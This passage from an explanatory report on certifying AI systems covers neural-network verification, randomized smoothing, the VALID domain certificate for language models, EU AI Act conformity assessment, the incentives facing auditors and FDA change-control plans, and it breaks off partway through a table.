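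Verifiers are programs too, and they make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool, 58 from another and one from the winner. On the transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have had a better method for this problem, but the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof there. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, wrote Vibecheck over two months, so assessors may soon see many verifiers whose code no person has read closely.

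Rounding errors can also invalidate a proof. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers, and different chips may round them differently. The network in the aircraft can therefore violate a proven property when an input is very close to a boundary. An assessor should ask for a margin larger than the rounding error and for confirmation from a second, independently written tool. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a much simpler program could check.

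### Randomised smoothing

Another approach, randomized smoothing, doesn't require analysing the network's units. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier from an existing one. To classify a photograph, the new classifier makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the photograph has little effect on this vote, because the added noise is much larger than the change.

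The guarantee depends on how one-sided the vote is. Suppose the noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the most common answer has probability $p_A$, and the runner-up has probability $p_B$. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change whose size is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With two possible answers, the formula reduces to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof uses the worst network consistent with the observed vote. For that network, a change of size $d$ lowers the probability of the leading answer to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long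 as $d < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

Suppose the retinal screener has to choose between "refer" and "don't refer", pixel values run from 0 to 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. Out of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph, 99,000 give "refer". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability is at least 98.9%, so

$$R = 0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.989) \approx 0.5 \times 2.29 \approx 1.1.$$

A radius of 1.0 would allow someone to change one pixel value completely, or 100 of them by about a tenth of the range each. Even a small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, and darkening all of them by a single level out of 255 is a change of size 1.5, which is outside the guarantee. The smoothed screener would very probably still give the same answer, but the formula does not prove it.

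This method works with a network of any size or design, because the proof uses only the votes, but it has several drawbacks. The guarantee is statistical, and in this example it has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each photograph. It applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the maker has to sell that version and run the network many times for each patient. Accuracy also falls as the guarantee becomes stronger. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues reported 67% ordinary accuracy for a smoothed classifier, and 49% when they counted only correct answers with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of 2.0, the best classifier had 57% ordinary accuracy and 19% guaranteed accuracy.

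### Stable answers can be wrong

The formula for $R$ does not depend on the correct answer, so a screener that returned "don't refer" for every photograph would have an unlimited radius even though it would miss every case of disease. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the formula to measure the strength of an attack that alters an image so that the smoothed classifier gets it wrong. The strength is the radius around the altered image within which the classifier provably keeps giving the same wrong answer.

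Showing that a stable prediction is also correct requires labelled data, so the 49% result on ImageNet depends on human labels for a sample of test images. Each guarantee also covers only one image and others close to it, so the software would have to calculate a new radius for each new patient's photograph. In 2019 that calculation took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

The small changes that these proofs cover are also a poor match for the changes that clinics will see. A new camera, a clouded lens or a dim room alters every pixel and usually takes the photograph far outside any guaranteed radius. Some signs of retinal disease, however, are spots only a few pixels wide. If the radius is large enough to add or erase such spots, a model guaranteed to give the same answer throughout it may miss the disease. Makers should therefore choose which changes the guarantee covers with the help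 of eye specialists. This kind of proof is most useful against deliberate tampering or sensor noise whose size engineers have measured.

### Keeping a language model on topic

Methods that bound changes to pixels don't transfer well to chatbots, because an attacker can type anything. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) instead bound the probability of a given output for every possible prompt. They divide replies into those inside the intended domain and those outside it. Within the second group, they define a set $F$ of forbidden replies, which excludes harmless gibberish.

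Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model $L$ gives the exact reply $y$ to the prompt $x$. The model has an *atomic certificate* for $y$ with bound $\varepsilon_y$ if

$$L(y \mid x) \le \varepsilon_y \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

It has a *domain certificate* with bound $\varepsilon$ if the same holds for every forbidden reply:

$$L(y \mid x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every } y \text{ in } F.$$

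An ordinary chatbot has no useful bound of this kind, since the right prompt might make it repeat almost anything. The proposed method, VALID, therefore adds a second, much smaller language model called the guide $G$. Developers train the guide only on text from the intended domain, and it never receives the user's prompt.

1. The main model $L$ writes a candidate reply $y$ to the prompt $x$. The reply is $N$ tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).
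2. The system calculates the probability of that reply under the main model, $L(y \mid x)$, and under the guide, $G(y)$.
3. It accepts the reply if $\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$, where the developer has chosen the threshold $k$ in advance.
4. Otherwise it discards the reply and asks the main model for another. After $T$ failed attempts, it declines to answer.

If $M$ is the combined system, its probability of giving the reply $y$ satisfies

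$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

The system can accept $y$ only if the main model's probability of producing it, $L(y \mid x)$, is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. The system makes at most $T$ attempts, so it outputs $y$ with probability at most $T \cdot 2^{kN} G(y)$. This bound doesn't depend on the prompt $x$, so even a perfect attacker cannot raise it.

Suppose $k = 2$, $T = 1$, and the guide assigns a probability of 0.01 to each of the ten tokens in a forbidden reply. The bound is $2^{20} \times 0.01^{10}$, or about $10^{-14}$. If a prompt made the main model more likely than that to give the reply, the system would reject the reply. For a forbidden reply of only three tokens, the bound is much weaker, at about 0.00006. Short replies are therefore harder to exclude, and even a one-word reply such as "yes" can be harmful.

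### The medical experiment

Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions. The main model, Llama-3-8B, had 8 billion parameters. They trained the guide, which had 184 million, on about 200,000 medical questions and answers. For forbidden replies, they used answers to general-knowledge questions on subjects such as geography.

Without restrictions, the main model scored 73.4% on a standard set of medical questions. The score fell to 66.7% when the threshold was set to give a bound of $10^{-5}$ for every forbidden reply in the sample, and to 47.7% for a bound of $10^{-10}$. A question counted as correct only if the main model chose the right option and the system also accepted the reference answer written out in full. The score therefore fell because the system rejected good medical answers to which the guide assigned too low a probability. The guide is small, and a better one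 might lead to fewer rejections.

A developer can work out the necessary bound from the number of requests. In an example from the paper, a system handles 10 requests a second and its owner can tolerate one lapse a year. That is about 315 million requests a year, so the bound has to be

$$\frac{1}{315{,}360{,}000} \approx 3 \times 10^{-9}$$

per request, which Emde and colleagues round to $10^{-9}$. The medical system would then score somewhere between 66.7% and 47.7%. At the more comfortable bound of $10^{-5}$, a determined attacker might obtain the same forbidden reply about 3,150 times a year.

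### One forbidden reply or any forbidden reply

The calculation limits each individual forbidden reply to one appearance a year. The owner presumably wants at most one forbidden reply of any kind a year, which is a far stronger requirement. A 40-word reply with 20 places where either of two words would do has more than a million wordings, and the calculation bounds each one separately. If each wording could appear once a year, the certificate would permit more than a million forbidden replies a year.

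In principle, the developer could add up the bounds for all forbidden replies. Emde and colleagues explain that this is impractical, because the number of replies grows exponentially with their length and nobody can describe the forbidden set precisely. The sum would probably be useless even if someone could calculate it. For replies of 20 tokens, with $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, the sum is the guide's total probability of writing a forbidden reply of that length, multiplied by $2^{40}$ (about a trillion). To bring the sum down to $3 \times 10^{-9}$, that probability would have to be below about $3 \times 10^{-21}$, and nobody could feasibly draw enough samples from the guide to establish this.

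The domain certificate also depends on a finite sample. Since nobody can list the whole forbidden set, the developer calculates the bound for a collection of forbidden replies and reports the largest value. A reply outside the collection may have a weaker bound. If 10,000 randomly chosen replies all meet the bound, the rule from clean testing gives 95% confidence that no more than about 0.03% of similar replies exceed it. But an attacker would look for those exceptions rather than choose replies at random. The developer can still use the formula to calculate the bound for any particular sentence that someone is worried about.

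A reply can also be on topic but wrong. The guide never receives the prompt, so it cannot be used to check whether a reply suits the question. In an example from the paper, a tax assistant might answer "Once a year" both when asked about tax returns, where the answer is sensible, and when asked about showering, where it is terrible advice. The guide also represents meaning only to a limited extent and may give similar probabilities to a correct medical instruction and its opposite. The certificate does not exclude a dangerous dose, because that is still medical text. The main model also keeps all its abilities, so the certificate supports the claim that the system's use is narrow, but not that its abilities are.

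### What to put in the approval file

A proof can support a claim when someone can write the requirement as a rule about inputs and outputs. ACAS Xu meets this condition because its inputs are physical quantities and its designers can state what the advice should be. Nobody can write a formula that identifies every photograph of a diseased retina, which is why clinics use a network for that task. The table applies this test to claims that a maker might want to include.

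| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network never reports "clear of conflict" for a close, head-on aircraft within stated limits | Proof for the whole region |
| Following the network's advice prevents collisions | Simulated encounters, and data on how accurate the sensors are |
| Changing any pixel by one level would not alter the message for this photograph | Proof, repeated for each photograph |
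| The screener catches at least 85% of cases | Trial in clinics |
| No prompt makes the assistant likely to give this particular reply | VALID's bound for that reply |
| The assistant goes off topic less than once a year | Adversarial tests and logs, which can only estimate the rate |
| The assistant never pays a refund above the shop's limit | Review or proof of the ordinary code that makes the payment |

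The last claim is the easiest to prove, because the network plays no part in enforcing the limit.

For each proof, the file should state the property in symbols and in plain words, the region it covers, and how often real inputs fall inside that region. It should also identify the exact model version, the arithmetic on the deployed hardware, and the verifier. The maker should list every property it tried to prove, including those that failed or ran out of time. Otherwise, the maker could try a hundred properties and report only the thirty that held, and the assessor would never see the counterexamples.

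## Choosing the assessment procedure and the assessor

By this point the maker of the retinal screener has a specification, trial results and perhaps some proofs, and somebody has to decide whether these are good enough. Depending on the law, the assessor may be the maker itself, a private body the maker hires, or a public authority. These assessors may reach different verdicts on the same file because they have different skills, see different parts of the evidence, and have different amounts to lose by refusing certification.

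### Four routes to a decision

| Route | Who decides | What they examine | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The maker | Its own documents, tests and procedures | The maker signs a declaration and starts selling; authorities may check later |
| Third-party certification | An outside body, usually one that the maker chooses and pays | The product, the maker's procedures, or both | A certificate, often with surveillance, which the body can withdraw |
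| Approval by a regulator | A public authority | The evidence that the maker submits, and sometimes its premises or trial sites | Permission to sell, often with conditions |
| Supervised in-house validation | Staff of the organisation that uses the model, but not those who built it | The model's design, data and results, before and during use | The organisation uses, restricts or rejects the model; a supervisor examines how well it makes such decisions |

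Banks developed in-house validation for the models they use to price loans and detect fraud. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency set the standard for this validation in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. They asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find a model's faults, are independent enough to report them, and have enough influence to get them fixed. Bank examiners check whether the validators are doing their job, rather than approving each model themselves.

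This arrangement suits banks because the validators can see all the data, and because the bank loses money if a model underestimates how many borrowers will default. The incentive to catch errors is weaker when they harm someone else, such as a reliable borrower whom the model turns down. A large hospital could similarly validate its own tuned copy of the Epic sepsis model, but a small clinic has nobody who could validate a retinal screener.

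Self-assessment is quick and cheap, and the maker knows the product best. It works fairly well when errors are easy to notice and reverse. Patients cannot tell that a screener has missed their disease, so they need someone else to check the maker's figures. A regulator such as the FDA does not depend on any one maker for its income, but it needs public money and scarce experts. A certification scheme can also combine these routes, for example by having a regulator approve the sepsis model and each hospital validate its own copy.

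### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. Under Article 43, the procedure depends mainly on why the system counts as high-risk, not on how difficult it is to assess.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows the procedure in Annex VI, which the Act calls internal control. The company checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. The same procedure applies to most of the other sensitive uses that the Act lists, including education. The company can also buy a voluntary certificate, but it does not replace internal control.

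Biometric systems, which include emotion recognition, are the exception. Their providers may have to follow Annex VII, under which a notified body (an assessor designated by an EU member state) reviews both the quality management system and the technical documentation. The notified body can ask for the training and test data, demand more evidence and run its own tests. After approval, it audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. A provider can choose internal control instead only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Harmonised standards are European standards, and systems that meet them are presumed to comply with the law once the EU has cited the standards in its Official Journal.

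An AI system in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure set by the law for that product. Most product laws draw on eight standard modules, labelled A to H. Under module B, for example, a notified body examines the product's design, and under module C the manufacturer ensures that its products match that design. Under module H, the notified body audits the manufacturer's whole quality system, and a variant called H1 adds an examination of the design. Jacobs and colleagues mapped the options for each type of product and found that Annex VII largely mirrors H1, but that few product laws offer H1. Medical device law has its own procedures. The maker of the retinal screener could choose either an audit of its quality system combined with a review of its technical documentation, or an examination of the design combined with checks on the finished product.

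The maker also has to find a notified body with the right designation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, introduced a list of codes for these designations. Some codes refer to a product law or a biometric use, and others to a technology, such as machine learning on images or generative AI. The screener's maker needs a body that covers both medical devices and image-processing systems. Existing medical device bodies can assess compliance with the AI Act if the authorities have already checked their independence and competence against some of the Act's rules, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

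### Examining both the product and its maker

Jacobs and colleagues argue that an assessment should cover both the AI system and the maker's quality management system, and that surveillance should follow. A single inspection cannot establish how a system will behave if it keeps learning or if nobody can fully predict its outputs. In those cases, much depends on whether the maker notices and deals with problems. The maker's written procedures are some evidence that it will, but only repeated checks can show whether its staff follow them.

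The authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, so they have experience of outside assessment and a professional interest in it. Their argument is weaker for a frozen model like the retinal screener, although the patients and clinics it serves will still change.

By this standard, the original Act fell short for AI in regulated products. It required a review of the technical documentation but no assessment of the quality management system unless the product law called for one. Modules B and C, for example, do not require it. The Commission's proposal to amend the Act would have added this assessment but deleted the rules on examining the AI system's documentation and testing the system. As Jacobs and colleagues pointed out, this would have reversed the problem. Under module H, a notified body could have approved the maker's procedures without examining the AI system.

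The adopted text fixes both faults. The new Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality management system and the surveillance described in Annex VII, and keeps the rules on access to data, further tests and access to the model. Jacobs and colleagues published their article a week before this text appeared in the Official Journal, so their criticism of the proposal no longer applies.

Providers of hiring software and most other listed systems still assess their own systems, and Annex VI has no equivalent of a notified body's surveillance. A rejected applicant is about as poorly able to notice an error as a screened patient, so it is hard to see why hiring and screening systems should get such different scrutiny.

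Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The European Union kept this option, provided that the manufacturer also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. But the surveillance rules in Annex VII describe the work of a notified body, and the amended article does not explain how they apply when the manufacturer chooses a route without one.

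Article 43(3) also covers fewer products now, because the amendment moved machinery from Section A of the Act's first annex to Section B, which already included vehicles and aircraft. For products in Section B, the AI requirements come through the sector's own law. The Commission must add such requirements, including ones on quality management, to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, but its new power does not cover which assessment procedure a manufacturer follows. The mapping by Jacobs and colleagues shows that machinery manufacturers can often choose modules B and C. An outside body could therefore examine the design of an AI safety component in a machine without auditing the quality management system behind it.

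Jacobs and colleagues see an especially serious gap in how the AI Act covers custom-made medical devices. Most of these devices need no outside assessment, even when medical device law places them in its highest risk class, so the Act does not count the AI systems in them as high-risk. Custom software that informs life-or-death treatment decisions could therefore escape the Act's high-risk requirements, and the adopted amendments do not change this.

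### Dates and standards

The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One unit on the market is enough to exempt the whole model. A maker that lawfully sold one copy of a retinal screener in July 2028 could keep selling the same design to private clinics without an AI Act assessment, though it would still need one under medical device law. This gives makers a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid improving them.

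The EU postponed these rules partly because the standards were late. In October 2026, CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. Providers that follow it are presumed to comply only after the EU cites it in the Official Journal, and only with the requirements it covers. The provider of a biometric system also needs standards or common specifications for the other requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight, before it can choose internal control. Further delays to the standards would therefore require more of these providers to use notified bodies.

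The requirements for products may also change again. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that it can limit the overlapping parts of the AI Act. It must also request standards that help makers comply with both sets of rules. Neither the specifications nor the standards are likely to set a pass mark for the retinal screener.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

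Many companies will hold a different certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001, well before these dates. This international standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its leadership, risk management, performance reviews and corrective action. Certification bodies already offer audits against it.

A clinic cannot use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to tell which of a company's two retinal screeners is better. Suppose one catches 92% of eye disease cases and the other catches 70%. One certificate could cover the work on both if the company has assessed their risks, reviewed their results and documented its decisions. An auditor might object if the company had ignored its own target for the weaker product, but the standard does not set a target for detecting eye disease.

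A verdict of "conforming" is limited even as evidence about management, because it doesn't show how well developed each practice is. In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) divided the standard's main clauses into 159 audit questions and applied them to a fictional operator of autonomous vehicles. They also scored how well developed each practice was, for example whether the operator monitored and improved it. Of the audit entries, 89.9% conformed, but only 34.3% of those reached the "High-assurance" category. Other reasonable definitions of that category gave figures from 22.4% to 46.2%.

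The operator was fictional and the researchers wrote the scoring rules, so these figures are not estimates for real companies. They do illustrate how an organisation can meet a requirement with a practice too weak for the risk. Surve and colleagues also stress that their more detailed score does not measure the vehicles' safety, because measuring that requires technical testing.

The certificate is most useful to a customer that buys several AI products from one company. The customer should check the scope printed on it, which may cover only one office or department. EN 18286 is closer to what a European regulator needs because it was written for the AI Act's rules on products, but it is also a management standard.

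### A self-assessment of emotion recognition

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) give a practical example of self-assessment in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Their system came from an art installation in which a webcam captures a visitor's face and the plot of a film changes with the visitor's apparent emotion. The software classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. They assessed the software with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six aspects of trustworthiness, but for lack of time they examined only reliability and fairness.

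They began with a reconstruction of the installation's original model, which classified 54% of validation images correctly. Its stated confidence in its answers averaged about 27%, close to the 25% that random guessing among four categories would justify. The documentation gave accuracy figures but did not reveal this problem, which the researchers found by running the model. The training data also had no information about age, sex or race, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well for different groups.

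The researchers then built a larger model, added images and used software to label the people in them by demographic group. The new model classified 68.19% of test images correctly, above the 60% minimum. Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men, and the largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points. Autischer and colleagues judged these gaps acceptable and concluded that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

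But accuracy was only 45.61% for people aged 70 or over. The researchers could not find more training images of people that age, and noted that older visitors were not the installation's main audience. They acknowledged that this problem would have to be solved before the system could be certified for other uses. An outside assessor might have asked them to exclude older visitors from the operating domain or to withhold the pass.

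An outsider might also have questioned the confidence scores. Average confidence rose to 78.7%, which the researchers counted as an improvement. But if that average covers the same test images, the model is now about ten percentage points more confident than it is accurate. The old model was underconfident, but overconfidence can be worse if someone relies on the scores.

The exercise clearly improved the product and is a good argument for starting an assessment during development. But it could not establish the system's compliance with the AI Act. Autischer and colleagues explain that the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and that completing it is not the Act's conformity assessment. They had not examined the other four aspects, which include transparency and data protection. The accuracy figure measured only agreement with labels, not with what people felt.

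### When the maker pays the assessor

Hiring an outside assessor removes one conflict of interest but creates another, because the maker usually chooses and pays the assessor and can hire a different one next time if it dislikes the result. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator.

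Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a reform of this system in a two-year experiment (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for the reform and left the others under the existing rules. Each selected plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

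Under the existing rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements indicated that 59% did. So even if every plant reported as over the limit really was, about 56% of the plants with a clean report were over it too. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the reformed one, so incompetence alone does not explain the false reports. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The state regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

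The trial tested the main changes together, so we can't tell from it how much each one contributed. Smoke measurements are also easier to repeat than judgements about whether a company's risk management is adequate. Nobody has run a comparable trial on assessors of AI systems. They may be more honest than the auditors in Gujarat were, especially where they have valuable reputations, but the incentives are similar enough that a regulator should check their honesty.

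An assessor can also miss a fraud without taking part in it, as the German notified body TÜV Rheinland did with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP had European approval for implants filled with medical-grade silicone, but for years it filled most of them with a cheaper industrial silicone. Roughly 300,000 women in 65 countries received its implants. TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008. It gave notice each time, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the visits. TÜV Rheinland never had the implants tested and never examined PIP's business records, which could have shown what silicone the company was buying. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

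The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not comply. EU medical device law now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. The equivalent for an AI system that screens retinal photographs would be to take a copy of the software from a clinic's computer without warning, confirm that it is the approved version, and run it on new photographs.

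### Making honest assessment pay

An assessor has a financial reason to be honest if the expected cost of passing a bad product is greater than the gain. Let $G$ be the future business that the assessor keeps by passing it, $q$ the probability that someone discovers the mistake, and $L$ the resulting loss from fines, damages and lost clients. The condition is

$$qL > G.$$

Suppose a maker's future fees are worth €250,000 to an assessor ($G$). To deter dishonesty, the assessor's loss if discovered ($L$) must exceed €5 million when the chance of discovery ($q$) is 5%, but only €500,000 when it is 50%. Regulators can therefore deter dishonesty by reducing $G$, raising $q$ or raising $L$.

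**Random assignment** reduces $G$, because a lenient assessor can't expect the same client to come back. It needs a reasonably large pool of competent assessors. If only two bodies in a country understand retinal imaging, choosing randomly between them changes little, and choosing from a wider pool may send the file to someone who doesn't understand retinal imaging. Random assignment also breaks up long relationships, in which an assessor may become too friendly with a client but also learns where the client's problems tend to be.

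**Central payment** also makes the assessor less dependent on the client. The FDA already works roughly this way, since makers pay it fees that do not depend on its decision. In a private market, the fee is difficult to set, because too low a fee encourages superficial work and too high a fee deters small companies from applying.

The AI Act now applies part of the Gujarat reform to a small group of systems. If a company's high-risk system runs on its own general-purpose model, or is part of a very large online platform, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment that the Act requires before sale. The Commission must assign the work to a notified body and can take the work away immediately if the body performs badly. The provider therefore no longer chooses its assessor, but it still pays the assessor directly. The rule does not cover medical devices or most other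 regulated products.

**Repeat checks** raise $q$, and for software they are unusually cheap. A public body that holds a sealed set of retinal photographs could draw a tenth of all certified screeners each year and run them on 100 new cases of disease. If it investigated every screener that caught 78 or fewer of the cases, it would detect one with a true sensitivity of 75% about 79% of the time and wrongly investigate one with a sensitivity of 85% about 4% of the time. An assessor would soon stand out if products it had certified repeatedly failed. Repeat checks work less well for quality management systems, because two competent auditors can reasonably disagree about the same system.

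**Assessor liability** raises $L$, but the loss may come too late to influence anyone's behaviour. Women with PIP implants sued TÜV Rheinland in several countries, and courts disagreed about what it owed them. A Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021, eleven years after the fraud was exposed. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless a member state bears the liability. Insurance helps victims get paid but also spreads the cost of a careless assessor's mistakes. Assessors facing unlimited damages for every error might refuse to assess new kinds of product. Liability for skipping specified checks would be easier to insure and to apply in court.

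Repeat checks are the best place to start, because regulators can introduce them without changing who appoints or pays assessors. They would also produce the evidence regulators need to decide whether the more disruptive changes are worthwhile.

### Competing private assessors

Another approach is to use competition between assessors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could opt in to certification by one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless or deceitful.

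Ball believes that private bodies could recruit experts and adopt new assessment methods faster than a government agency, and that competition would keep costs down. Some bodies could also specialise in particular kinds of product. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient body. Ball responds that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end the legal protection of all its clients. Each developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a body that also certifies careless companies.

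This threat works only if the commission is willing to carry it out. Revoking the licence of a body with two clients would be easy, but if the body certified half the industry, revocation would punish many careful companies and the commission would face great pressure to find another solution. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. For the threat to work, companies would also need to know in advance that their assessor was negligent, and in most cases that becomes clear only after something has gone wrong.

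Ball also recognises that assessors will be hard to keep independent, since many people with the right skills will come from the companies under assessment and may own shares in them. He suggests requiring staff to sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who are recent industry employees. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but the assessor would still compete for the developers' business.

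Ball's proposal concerns the most advanced general-purpose models, and its legal protection would help the maker of a narrow system much less. Hardly anyone will misuse a retinal screener. Its maker worries about lawsuits over disease missed in ordinary use, which Ball's protection would not cover. Extending the protection to those errors would make certification more attractive, but injured patients would then bear the losses from a bad assessment. In the EU, government-authorised private assessors already compete for clients, and makers get no such protection. Jacobs and colleagues point out that passing a conformity assessment does not shield a company from product liability.

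Competition among assessors would be safer for narrow systems than for general-purpose models if all assessors had to use the same pass marks and sealed test sets. They could then compete on price and speed, and a regulator could check their verdicts by repeating tests itself. If each body could write its own standards, as Ball proposes, a high pass rate might mean good products or easy tests, and customers would struggle to tell which.

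### An early test of third-party assurance

There is still little evidence about how well outside assessors do when they examine a whole AI project. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for this that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed and tried for the first time. The first step is to identify the people responsible for a system, from the leaders who commissioned it to its users and the people it affects. The assessor interviews them about every stage from the original idea to monitoring, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a detailed scoring table to grade both the process and its results at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report gives one of four overall grades. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

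The researchers tried the process on two systems. One labelled business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. The other, which a public agency was still testing, helped allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, then asked six experts in auditing and governance for their opinion of the process.

The interviews uncovered problems that a test of accuracy would miss. The company had built the document tool partly because its leaders wanted to be seen using AI, and had not adequately consulted the employees meant to use it. One person who worked on it described "building something that no one was asking for". In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model affected people afterwards but had no way to find out. Both projects had also lost staff, and with them some knowledge of why earlier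 teams had made their choices. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can carry out only one assessment, it may gain most from an early one.

The trial did not test the other half of the process. The researchers collected no data, documentation or figures on model performance, so nobody knows whether their scoring table would identify an inaccurate model. They also used the first project to design the table, so the housing project is the fairer test. The experts generally found the process clear and comprehensive, but they had seen only a ten-minute presentation of it. Some of the funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accountancy firm that sells assurance services.

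The experts disagreed about how often assessors would make mistakes, and some thought the consequences could be severe. One found the process too general, and several suggested versions for particular industries. A narrow system makes that easier, because the assessor can ask a specific question, such as whether the trial included enough patients with clouded lenses, instead of asking generally whether testing was adequate.

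Getting companies to take part may be harder than improving the questions. One of the experts, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" volunteering for an outside assessment, since internal teams know the business and the system better. Companies with the most to hide are also the least likely to volunteer, so they are unlikely to be assessed by outsiders unless a law, an insurer or a large customer requires it.

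## Approving changes to a certified system

A certificate for the retinal screener covers one numbered software version used with one camera. The maker will soon have reasons to change both. Clinics report photographs that the model handled badly, a better camera comes out, a hospital wants a copy tuned to its own patients, or a component needs replacing. Any of these changes could make the screener better or worse, and the trial of the old version cannot show which. Repeating the whole assessment each time would be slow and expensive, and some makers would leave known faults in place to avoid it. A change plan is a compromise in which the maker lists future changes and the tests each must pass, and the assessor approves the list along with the product.

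### The FDA's change plans

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve change plans. The agency's current recommendations for AI are in its final guidance from August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the guidance's three parts and six worked examples, which also appear in the FDA's December 2024 edition. Plans are optional and cover only changes that would otherwise need a new application. FDA officials explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that a maker has to file a new application to add a plan to a product already on sale.

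The plan starts by describing the modifications. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test, all within the product's intended use. The maker also states how often it expects to update the product, whether people or software will install the updates, and whether every customer will get the same version.

The protocol for building and testing each change comes next. It covers how new data are collected and split into training and test sets, which parts of the model the maker may retrain, how the change is tested and what it must achieve to pass, and how the update is released to users. The release procedure includes new labelling, security checks, monitoring and the conditions for going back to the old version.

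Finally, an impact assessment compares the unmodified device with the device after each change, then considers the combined effect of all the changes. For example, accepting a new camera and lowering the screener's referral threshold might each be harmless, but together they could produce more false referrals than the specialists can see.

If a new version fails its tests, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The FDA lets the maker test again if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if a faulty disk corrupted the photographs, but a determined maker could use it to get a second try. An assessor should therefore ask for a record of every test, including abandoned ones.

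Other countries may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) completed *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* in August 2026. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the document lists principles for regulators writing their own rules and the main elements of a manufacturer's plan.

### Which changes fit a plan

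In each of the FDA's six hypothetical examples, the agency has already authorised a device with a plan, and the maker then wants to change something.

| Device | Fits the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
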